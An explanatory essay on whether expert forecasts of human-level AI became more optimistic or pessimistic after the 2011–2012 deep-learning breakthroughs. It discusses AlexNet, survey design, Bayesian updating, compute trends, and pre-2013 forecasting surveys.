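# Did AI Forecasts Become More Optimistic or Pessimistic After the Deep-Learning Breakthroughs of 2011 and 2012?

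## What happened in 2011 and 2012, and what is claimed about forecasts since?

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence estimate when machines will be able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and surveys have collected them since at least 1972, when the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues how many years it would take. Around 2011 and 2012, deep neural networks, a method most researchers had dismissed, surprised the field when they began to beat the established techniques in speech recognition and then in image recognition, sometimes by very wide margins. The best-known surveys from before and after these breakthroughs seem to show forecasts moving later, although one might expect the breakthroughs to have moved them earlier.

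### Deep neural networks

A neural network is a large set of small mathematical functions, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron weights the numbers it receives, combines them and passes on the result. The neurons are arranged in layers. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a probability for each thing the photograph might show. The layers in between are called "hidden", and *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) defines a deep network as one with more than one hidden layer.

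The network's weights start out random. A training program runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. The program works out these adjustments by starting at the last layer and going backwards, a procedure called backpropagation that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularized in 1986. After enough examples, the network starts to get new cases right too.

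The basic idea was old by 2012. In the 1990s banks were already using Yann LeCun's networks to read checks, and at one point these handled more than a tenth of all checks deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But the networks did badly on larger, more complex pictures, and many researchers turned to other methods. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later wrote that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" such networks until 2012, as quoted in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019). Their own work was neglected, so they are not neutral, but the contest entries of the time support their account.

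Scale made much of the difference. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) credit more layers, better starting weights, finer output categories and much faster hardware. The hardware was the graphics processing unit, a video game chip that suits backpropagation very well.

### Speech first, then images

Speech recognizers of the time used a statistical model called the Gaussian mixture model to identify which speech sound a snippet of audio most resembled. In 2009 researchers replaced it with a deep network on a small benchmark and did only slightly better than the best rival system. The large gains came over the next three years, when groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM applied deep networks to speech recognition with large vocabularies.

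On Switchboard, a public test of transcribing telephone conversations, the share of wrong words fell by a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older method reached 18.6% with nearly seven times as much training speech. In Microsoft's Bing voice search, the share of sentences transcribed entirely correctly rose from 63.8% to 69.6%, and Google's voice input made 23% fewer errors than with the best older model. Gains were smaller on English broadcast news, where the error rate fell from 18.8% to 17.5%, and on YouTube videos, where transcripts still had nearly half their words wrong. Hinton and colleagues were reporting on their own method, though anyone could check the Switchboard figures against rival systems.

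The image result was more dramatic. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team built ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled photographs, and from 2010 they ran a yearly contest on a subset of it with 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and the organizers counted it as right if one of them matched the label. They allowed five because a photograph labeled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) lists every entry. The best program got 28.2% of the photographs wrong in 2010 and 25.8% wrong in 2011, and neither year's winner was a neural network.

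In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at Toronto, entered a deep network, now called AlexNet, in the contest. Its error rate was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The runner-up's was 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the contest would have recorded no progress in 2012. It is harder to say how far the result departed from the earlier trend, because that trend was only two years old, as the research group AI Impacts notes in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

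AlexNet closely resembled LeCun's networks from the 1990s but was about a thousand times larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers compared with 60,000. Krizhevsky presented it in Florence in October 2012, and within months Google paid $44 million for the company he had formed with Sutskever and Hinton.

### How quickly the field followed

Contest entrants switched to deep learning over about two years. Dotan and Milli count no deep-learning entries in 2010 or 2011 and one in 2012. The vast majority of entries used deep networks by 2013, and nearly all did by 2014.

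Computer science as a whole moved more slowly. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, sorted about 131,000 papers from an online archive and found that deep learning accounted for 3% of the papers before 2012 and 15% afterwards. The 15% figure is an average over several years of steep growth, and the average deep-learning paper in their collection dates from about the end of 2015. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treat the 2012 contest as an unexpected shock to the field. They find that deep-learning keywords were rare at two large AI conferences before that year but common afterwards.

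This chronology determines which surveys count as "before". One of the most cited surveys, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, is also the hardest to classify. They gave the same questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. The results were published in 2016, but the questionnaires went out in November 2012, December 2012, April 2013 and May 2013, so the first group answered about a month after Florence.

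All four groups answered after AlexNet, but it had probably not yet changed their thinking. Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to the kind of AI they had in mind, and let people choose as many as they liked. Only 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science (47.9%). This suggests that AlexNet had not yet won over the field, though it isn't conclusive, since a respondent could know about AlexNet and doubt that it led anywhere near human-level AI. It is safest to treat surveys up to 2011 as before the breakthroughs, those of 2012 and 2013 as during them, and later ones as after. Even this division is rough, because a speech researcher at Microsoft had seen the evidence by 2011, while a logician in Athens may not have considered it until 2015.

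### Dates and distances

In this literature, a forecast is optimistic if it puts human-level AI early and pessimistic if it puts it late. The terms don't describe whether the AI would be good for anyone. Surveys usually ask respondents for the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that human-level AI will have arrived. The 50% year is the median date, and the years remaining are the median date minus the year in which the person gave the forecast.

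A forecast's date can stay the same or move later even as its distance from the present shrinks. Someone who predicted 2040 in 2010 and again in 2015 has kept the same date, but the distance has shrunk from 30 years to 25. If the second prediction had been 2043, the date would have moved later, but the distance would still have shrunk, to 28 years. According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 25 years away, and Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions do tend to cluster around that distance whenever one asks. If forecasts always stayed 25 years away, the predicted date would move back by a year every year, even if forecasters never felt more pessimistic.

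Some movement towards later dates also comes simply from time passing. Suppose that in 2010 a researcher was sure that human-level AI would arrive by 2070 and thought every moment until then equally likely. Their median date was 2040. If it hasn't arrived by 2015, the first five years drop out and the median moves to the middle of 2042, even though the researcher has learned nothing else about AI. Forecasts have to move later by more than this to show that people became more pessimistic.

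Forecasts also differ in what they predict will arrive. Müller and Bostrom used the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, for a machine "that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". In 2016 AI Impacts ran the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts used the same initials for a more demanding standard, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A person could give a later date for the second than for the first without contradiction. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term. It means roughly an AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, and forecasters fill in the details themselves.

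### What people claim, and three ways to mean it

The impression that forecasts moved later comes largely from lists like AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the group later extended to include its own 2016 survey. In the earlier surveys that asked for a 50% year, the medians fell between 2035 and 2050. In the 2016 survey, the median was 2056 at the earliest. When AI Impacts asked instead about the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the median was 2106 at the earliest. The difference between the two 2016 results is a framing effect, meaning that it comes from the wording or format of the question, and it is far larger than the gap between the earlier surveys and the 2016 one.

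In *SSC Journal Club*, a blog post, Alexander (2017) compared the 2016 survey with Müller and Bostrom's, as many readers have done since, and observed that deep learning had taken off in between. He also observed that the older survey had drawn too heavily on futurist conferences, which is reason enough to distrust the comparison. A further apparent move towards pessimism came soon after. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported that an aggregate 50% date for HLMI had moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in their own 2019 survey, which questioned some of the earlier respondents again. Published reviews of the later surveys disagree on the overall direction.

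"Forecasts became more pessimistic" can mean at least three things: individual researchers changed their own predicted dates, the field's average prediction changed, or the predictions being published changed. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

An invented example shows how far apart they can be. In it, a field has five researchers in 2010, whose median dates are 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050, so the middle date is 2040. Only the most pessimistic researcher, at 2050, writes for the newspapers. Four newcomers may join by 2015, with dates of 2060, 2065, 2070 and 2080.

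| What happens by 2015 | The original five | Middle date of the field | Date in the newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomers join and nobody changes their mind | No change | From 2040 to 2050 | Still 2050 |
| The newcomers join and each of the original five moves five years earlier | Five years earlier | From 2040 to 2045 | From 2050 to 2045 |
| Nobody joins, but the most optimistic researcher takes over the newspaper column | No change | Still 2040 | From 2050 to 2030 |

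The troublesome case is the one with movement on both sides, where everyone who was in the field in 2010 has become more optimistic but the field as a whole looks more pessimistic.

Statisticians call it a composition effect when a group's average changes because its membership has changed. Such an effect is plausible in AI after 2012, because many people were entering the field. The ImageNet contest drew 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014.

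A survey's design determines which of the three claims it can test. A cross-section questions one group of people once. A repeated cross-section asks a fresh sample the same question some years later, which can show that the field's average forecast moved but not whether any individual's forecast did. That requires a panel, in which the same people answer the same question more than once, though a panel misses newcomers to the field and loses people who stop replying. Claims about published predictions need a different kind of evidence, because nobody sampled the people who made them.

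Most comparisons of forecasts from before and after 2012 set one group's answer to one question beside another group's answer to a different question, so they are neither repeated cross-sections nor panels. Müller and Bostrom saw this difficulty and worded their questions to resemble earlier ones, hoping to see how answers change over time. But their own example has the same problem. They describe respondents at a 2011 conference as "a bit more guarded" than those at a 2009 one, with a median of 2050 against 2040. The 2011 median was for human-level machine intelligence, while the 2009 median was for a machine that could pass the Turing test, meaning it could pass as a human in conversation.

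A claim about forecasts after the breakthroughs must be made more specific before anyone can check it. One question is whether researchers who already had a date in mind before autumn 2012 later changed it by more than the passing of time would explain. Another is whether the typical forecast in the field changed, with the definition and wording held fixed. A third is whether published predictions followed either change.

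## Should faster progress have moved forecasts earlier?

The argument that forecasts should have moved earlier after 2012 is that less work remained and researchers seemed to be doing it faster. A machine with human-level abilities has to recognize speech and images, among many other things, and programs had suddenly become much better at both. By this argument, anyone who kept the same date or chose a later one must have overlooked that progress.

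This leaves out how much progress the researcher already expected. Someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI would probably arrive by 2040 was already assuming thirty years of fairly impressive results, because hardly anyone thinks machines will be unable to label photographs until just before they reach human level. If progress was only as fast as they expected, they had no reason to move their forecast earlier, however fast that was. Progress should move a forecast earlier only if it was more likely to happen in a world where human-level AI is close than in one where it is far away.

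### How far one result should move a date

Suppose that in 2011 a researcher is weighing two views. On the scaling view, existing methods will reach human level once they have enough data and computing power, and the median wait is 25 years. On the new-ideas view, somebody must first invent something quite different, and the median wait is 80 years. The researcher puts a 30% probability on the scaling view and 70% on the new-ideas view. To keep the sums easy, the chance that human-level AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, is constant at about 2.7% on the scaling view and 0.9% on the new-ideas view. All these numbers are invented.

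The probability that human-level AI has still not arrived after t years is then

0.3 × 2^(−t/25) + 0.7 × 2^(−t/80)

which falls to one half after about 55 years. That is the researcher's overall median.

Now a striking result appears. Beforehand, the researcher would have given it a probability of 0.5 if the scaling view is right and 0.2 if the new-ideas view is right. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the scaling view is right in 300, and the result appears in 150 of those. The new-ideas view is right in the other 700, and the result appears in 140 of those. The scaling view is therefore right in 150 of the 290 worlds where the result appears, so its probability rises to about 52%. With the new weights in the formula, the median wait drops by 13 years, to about 42 years.

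If the result had been equally likely on both views, it would not have changed the probability of the scaling view. With a probability of 0.5 on each, the result would appear in 150 scaling worlds and 350 new-ideas worlds, so scaling worlds would still make up 30% of the 500 worlds where it appears. This holds however impressive or valuable the result is.

| What the researcher sees | Probability of the scaling view | Median wait |
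|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 55 years |
| The result, at 0.5 on the scaling view and 0.2 on the new-ideas view | 52% | 42 years |
| The result, at the same probability on both views | 30% | 55 years |
| No result, when it had a probability of 0.5 or 0.2 | 21% | 62 years |

The size of the change also depends on what a researcher already believed. Someone who was already 90% sure of the scaling view would have a median wait of about 27 years, and the same result would shorten it by only a year and a half. So the people who understood neural networks best before 2012 had the least reason to change their forecasts afterwards.

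Whether AlexNet should have changed a researcher's forecast depends on what that researcher thought was holding AI back. AlexNet was an old design at about a thousand times the size, which made it close to a direct test of the scaling view. Its makers also reported that, judging by all their experiments, they could probably improve the results just by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. Anyone who believed that neural networks had reached their ceiling in the 1990s should have found this hard to explain. But a researcher who thought the hard part was reasoning, planning, or common sense could accept all this and still have no reason to change their forecast, because they could consider good image labeling equally likely whether or not the scaling view was right.

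### Was AlexNet a surprise?

AI Impacts tried to measure how far AlexNet departed from the earlier trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts a new result into years of progress at the past rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed. The best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points, nearly four years' progress at the old rate. Since only one year had passed, AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

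A straight line describes error rates poorly, though, because cutting the rate from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which treats every halving as equal progress, and with the reciprocal of the error rate, which gives even more credit for improvements at the low end. AlexNet was four years ahead of the trend on the logarithm and six on the reciprocal. AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it is more than ten years ahead, and AlexNet did not reach that on any of the three measures.

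This trend has only two points, the minimum that the method allows, and AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". Small changes to either point greatly affect the result. If the 2011 winner had misclassified 26.7% of the photographs instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been almost eleven years ahead on the reciprocal measure and would have counted as a substantial discontinuity. The contest's organizers also changed some of the object categories in both years, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, so the three error rates don't come from quite the same test.

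Ten years is also a high threshold for judging whether people were surprised. The group set it to search the history of technology for jumps, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports 88 jumps of at least ten years across 38 trends, including 39 of at least a hundred years. These figures don't show how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain them. Forecasters can be astonished by a result well below the threshold, and if everyone in the field knows a larger jump is coming, it can surprise nobody.

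More importantly, Dotan and Milli found that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011. The earlier trend in error rates therefore reflects the progress of other methods and doesn't show what people believed about neural networks.

People's recollections are more useful here, and they suggest real surprise. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that most vision researchers thought a network would never learn to classify objects in natural photographs just from labeled examples. As the winners, the three may have overstated the doubts they faced, but Fei-Fei Li, who had no particular attachment to neural networks, remembers it in much the same way. After two contests with only small gains, she had begun to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms. Understanding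 AI quotes her as saying that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

Vision researchers who had followed earlier work on deep networks would have been less surprised by AlexNet than those who hadn't. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) reports that deep networks won a 2011 contest in recognizing traffic signs with an error rate of 0.56%. The rate was twice as high for human test subjects and six times as high for the best method without neural networks. Schmidhuber helped build the winning system, but notes that traffic signs are a "highly restricted" domain. In February 2012, eight months before Florence, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) announced networks that could match people at reading handwritten digits and beat them at recognizing traffic signs, while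 traditional methods could do neither.

So most vision researchers probably were surprised that AlexNet's method won, but the win was much weaker evidence about how soon machines would do everything else. Even in Florence, researchers argued about whether the success would carry over to related tasks such as finding several objects in one scene, and it took another year or two of work to settle the question. Anyone who waited for that work would have changed their forecast gradually, and perhaps not until 2014.

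### How progress can push dates later

A success can expose a hidden obstacle. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself the board game Go and became better than any human player. This took about 2.5 million games, which *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) converts to roughly 300 years of play at an hour a game. A researcher might have been impressed by the result but dismayed by how much practice it took, since many jobs don't allow anyone to practice for that long.

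A task can also turn out to require less than people had thought. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written an essay on how beliefs about AI should change, gives chess as an example, since people learned less about AI in general from a machine's victory than they had expected to. If a chess program wins by a method that is useless for anything else, a forecaster who was counting on chess as a milestone can no longer do so, and learns that more progress is still needed than they had thought.

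Progress can also be fast and still fall short of what the forecaster thought possible. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 didn't bring the atypically fast progress that had seemed quite plausible. It also found a reasonable case that the year's steady progress made full automation by 2033 more likely, but concluded that this didn't outweigh the reasons for moving the forecast later.

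The most instructive case is an argument about computing power, or compute, from about 2018 to 2021. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Many readers saw this as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used it to argue that near-term AGI was plausible.

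Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, thought the opposite conclusion was at least as natural. People had already seen how much progress the field had made, so if it had used far more compute than they realized, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they realized. Growth at that speed would also soon become too expensive to continue. Garfinkel noted that when drug companies spend more and more on research for the same number of drugs, people take it as a bad sign, and asked why AI should be different.

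Carey had already calculated when the largest runs would become too expensive. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, and at the current rate the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about three and a half to four and a half years. The US government could continue for five or six years if it spent 1% of national output, roughly the share that went to the Manhattan Project. Specialized chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so the trend could last ten years at most.

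But Carey also found that if the trend lasted only another three and a half years, the largest run would use as much compute as simulating a human brain for eighteen years, on a mid-range estimate of what a brain requires. That raises the chance of human-level AI in the next few years and lowers it in the years after the money runs out. If a forecaster thinks human-level AI will probably not arrive before then, their median date moves later, because most of their probability falls in the slower period that follows.

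Carey's prediction was half right, in that OpenAI's trend did break. The blog post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling in the size of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. In 2022 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that the growth could not last long and might already be slowing.

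Overall, however, compute kept growing and AI kept improving. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, find that compute grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. So did the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. This is hard to reconcile with a near-standstill up to 2021, but a trend based only on the largest training run depends heavily on which run it starts from. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks OpenAI had overestimated the speed, and that compute was doubling every six to ten months. Growth at that slower pace is much easier to afford.

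The argument also left out better algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training a network to AlexNet's level of accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Hardware improvements at the historical rate would have cut the cost of training only 11-fold over the same period, and the two gains multiply.

Garfinkel and Carey still reasoned from the best figures available, and Carey was right about OpenAI's trend. People still make similar arguments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want returns before they pay for the next one. But the argument can't explain why forecasts looked late in the 2016 survey, since OpenAI published its figures two years afterwards. At most, it could have influenced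 the 2019 survey and later ones.

### What passing time does to a date

As years pass without human-level AI, a forecast's median date moves later by an amount that depends on the shape of its probability distribution and can be calculated exactly.

Let f(t) be the forecaster's original probability density for arrival at time t, which is high in years when they think arrival likely and low in years when they don't. Let F(t) be the total probability of arrival by time t. If t comes and human-level AI hasn't arrived, the forecaster discards everything before t. The probability that remains is 1 − F(t), and the new median, M(t), is the date that cuts this remainder in half:

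F(M(t)) = F(t) + ½(1 − F(t)) = ½(1 + F(t))

Differentiating both sides with respect to t gives f(M(t)) × M′(t) = ½f(t), and so

M′(t) = f(t) / (2 f(M(t)))

M′(t) is the number of years the median date moves for each year that passes. It is large when the forecaster thought arrival around now was likely compared with arrival around the median date. Statisticians call the years remaining, M(t) − t, the median residual lifetime. They use it for things like machines that haven't broken down yet, and the software package *reslife* (2023) calculates it for the standard curves.

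The table applies the formula to four forecasters who hear no news between 2011 and 2016. The last is the researcher who gave the scaling view 30% and the new-ideas view 70%.

| Forecast in 2011 | Median date in 2011 | Median date in 2016 | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chance every year | 2041 | 2046 | 30, then 30 |
| Spread evenly from 2011 to 2071 | 2041 | 2043.5 | 30, then 27.5 |
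| A bell curve around 2041 with almost nothing before 2016 | 2041 | 2041 | 30, then 25 |
| Torn between the scaling and new-ideas views | 2066 | 2072 | 55, then 56 |

If a forecaster thinks AI, while it has yet to arrive, has the same chance of arriving every year, f(t) is always twice f(M(t)), so the median date moves a full year later every year. This forecaster could keep saying that AI is 30 years away for the rest of their life without making a mistake. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that a constant distance is weaker proof that forecasters ignore the evidence than people often think, because some reasonable forecasts also stay the same distance away as time passes.

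The bell curve in the table has a standard deviation of ten years, and its median moves by only about three weeks. A forecaster with this curve thought AI was very unlikely to arrive before 2016, so the years that passed without it give almost no reason to change the forecast.

After five years without human-level AI, the torn researcher's forecast date has moved more than five years later. Those five years were slightly more likely on the new-ideas view, so the researcher's probability for the scaling view falls from 30% to 28%. The researcher can honestly report that human-level AI is further away than it was five years ago, although nothing has gone wrong.

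An unchanged date is therefore ambiguous. Suppose two people forecast 2041 in 2011 and again in 2016. If the first assumes a constant yearly chance, that person's date should have moved to 2046, so something must have raised their estimate of the chance from about 2.3% a year to 2.7%. If the second uses the bell curve, that person's view has not changed. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is the best-known case of a researcher who kept his date through these years, and his forecast is hard to interpret from the date alone.

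Where a survey collected 10% and 90% dates, they help distinguish a constant yearly chance from the bell curve. With a median of 2041, a constant yearly chance implies a 10% date around 2016 and a 90% date around 2111, while the bell curve implies 2028 and 2054. If a survey published only its medians, readers can't tell which of the two fits its forecasts.

### "They should have updated"

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, shows that rational forecasters can know which way they will probably change their minds next. People sometimes claim that this is impossible, because forecasters who knew would change their minds now. But someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. The 1% chance that it will fall to zero balances the likely small rise.

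The correct rule is that a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a blog post, calls this the conservation of expected evidence. The torn researcher follows this rule. Before the striking result, there is a 29% chance that their probability for the scaling view will rise to 52% and a 71% chance that it will fall to 21%, which average out to 30%. But most of the time this researcher will become more pessimistic. The rule applies to probabilities, so the medians don't have to balance exactly.

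The drift from passing time works the same way. In 2011, the forecaster with a constant yearly chance and a median of 2041 should have been 89% sure that their median in 2016 would be 2046. The other 11% was the chance that human-level AI would have arrived by then. A field could therefore predictably move its dates later in most years without anyone making an error.

There is still a limit on how far people should expect their forecasts to move. Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that a probability they assign will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. A researcher who in 2011 gave human-level AI by 2030 a 2% chance was implying at least 90% confidence that their estimate would never reach 20%. If it did, either they had seen something very unexpected or the 2% had been a poor estimate.

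Carlsmith thinks the second possibility is common. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards, though he wasn't sure he had seen enough new evidence to justify the change. He advises people to say "oops" and move on rather than defend an old number for the sake of consistency. Many of the dates researchers gave before 2012 were probably answers to a question they had never thought hard about. A researcher who said 2080 on a questionnaire in 2011 and 2045 a few years later may have been reacting to AlexNet or thinking properly about the question for the first time.

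To show that researchers should have moved their dates earlier after AlexNet, a critic would have to know how likely researchers had thought such a result was, and how much more likely it was if human-level AI was close than if it was far off. The commonly cited surveys from before 2012 asked for dates, not for the results researchers expected along the way. An informal poll by the economist Robin Hanson did ask about progress, but only over the previous twenty years. AI's rapid progress since AlexNet can't replace this missing evidence, because nobody in 2013 had seen it, although it does make the early dates look wise.

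## What did researchers forecast before and during the breakthroughs?

In at least eight surveys between 1972 and May 2013, respondents estimated when human-level AI would arrive. None of the surveys targeted machine-learning researchers as a group, although these researchers went on to make or adopt the breakthroughs.

Michie's poll came first and Müller and Bostrom's last. In between, William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation questioned technology experts, and the futurist Bruce Klein questioned people online. Alexander Kruel interviewed experts one by one. The other three surveys took place at the conferences AI@50 (which marked fifty years of the field), AGI-09 (for researchers trying to build general AI), and Winter Intelligence (on the future of machine intelligence).

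| Year | Respondents | What they dated | Replies (response rate) | Median date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie: British and American computer scientists | A computing system with adult human-level intelligence | 67 (unknown) | 1992 to 2022 | 20 to 50 |
| 2005 | Bainbridge: technology experts | The means to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain | 26 (unknown) | 2085 | 80 |
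| 2006 | AI@50: conference participants | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 123 (unknown) | After 2056 | More than 50 |
| 2007 | Klein: online contacts | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | 888 (unknown) | 2030 to 2050 | 23 to 43 |
| 2009 | AGI-09: conference participants | Passing the Turing test | 21 (unknown) | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | Winter Intelligence: conference participants | Machines that can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 (about 41%) | 2050 | 39 |
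| 2011–12 | Kruel: experts in AI and related areas | AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 20 full answers from 37 people | 2035 | 23 or 24 |
| Nov. 2012 | Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI | HLMI, able to do most human professions as well as a typical human | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 36 |
| Dec. 2012 | Müller and Bostrom: general AI conferences | The same | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 28 |
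| Apr. 2013 | Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI association | The same | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 37 |
| May 2013 | Müller and Bostrom: most-cited AI authors | The same | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 37 |

The first four surveys asked for a date or a range of dates without mentioning probabilities. Some people may have given the date they thought most likely and others a date they felt safe naming, so these medians may not be equivalent to 50% dates.

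### One early poll and a long gap

Accounts of Michie's poll differ. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the clearest version, which Firschein and Coles published in 1973. In it, 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Müller and Bostrom give 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25% for five possible answers. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. The percentages for the same three periods would then be 29%, 31% and 40%, close to the 1973 figures.

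The middle respondent therefore chose the 20-to-50-year range. If the answers were spread evenly within it, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. AI Impacts gives a median of 50 years, or 2022, treating "50" as an estimate rather than the end of a range. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who thought 35 years might have rounded up to 50.

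The computer scientists in Michie's poll were not very optimistic, although early AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, which some of them earned. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978, but by 1970 he had moved his date for such a machine to about 1994. Minsky and Good volunteered their views, and Muehlhauser suspects that more skeptical researchers had less reason to publish theirs. Michie's poll is useful because it also included people who might never have written down a prediction.

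Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey until 2005. He finds that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the next few decades. AI again received heavy funding in the early 1980s, but the excitement was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. A collection of public forecasts he examined includes only three from between 1971 and 1992. With so little data, nobody can check whether researchers predicted earlier dates for human-level AI during that boom or later ones after it ended, which would have been a useful precedent for 2012.

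### Two late medians and a large online poll

The two most pessimistic results before 2012 came either from people who were mostly not AI researchers or from an unusually demanding question. Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to date 76 possible inventions. Their median date for having the knowledge and computing power to match a human brain was 2085. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, few of them worked in AI. The contributors included a director at the National Science Foundation and someone from a US defense agency.

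At AI@50, held at Dartmouth College, participants voted on how soon machines could simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who answered, 41% chose more than 50 years, 41% chose never, and 19% thought it could happen within 50 years.

The word "every" probably explains many of the "never" answers. On the same day, participants voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. 46% said within 50 years and only 14% said never. People can know how to build something long before they build it, but that difference between the questions doesn't easily explain the gap in "never" answers. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014) reports Muehlhauser's suggestion that some people took the question about every aspect of intelligence to include consciousness.

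The voters' level of expertise is also unclear. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes them as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, whereas Muehlhauser thinks many were probably students. Both may be partly right, since the attendees included all the living participants of the 1956 Dartmouth conference and a group of graduate students funded by the US military's research agency.

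Klein's online poll drew 888 answers, more than all the others combined. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind, and roughly half of them gave dates before 2050. If the respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI, the large sample would not correct for that bias.

### The general-AI conferences and Kruel's interviews

In March 2009 Goertzel and colleagues surveyed 21 people at AGI-09 in Washington. Seventeen did AI research, and six were doctoral students. Most expected human-level AI fairly soon, as one might expect of people who had chosen to work on it. They estimated dates for four milestones, including AI that could pass a third-grade exam (median 2030), pass the Turing test (2040) and do Nobel-quality science (2045).

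The respondents disagreed about which milestone would come first. One argued that the Turing test was harder than Nobel-quality science, because a machine that could do such science would also have to hide its superiority to pass as human. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the test was also ambiguous enough for some participants to ask how long the conversation would last. The organizers told them to assume an hour rather than five minutes, since a simple chatbot might pass a five-minute test. A 2040 date for the Turing test is therefore a rather poor guide to when the respondents expected a machine to do every job.

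The survey also recorded which methods respondents found promising three years before AlexNet. Most favored a design that combined several approaches. None of the specific methods listed, including neural networks, had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory did best.

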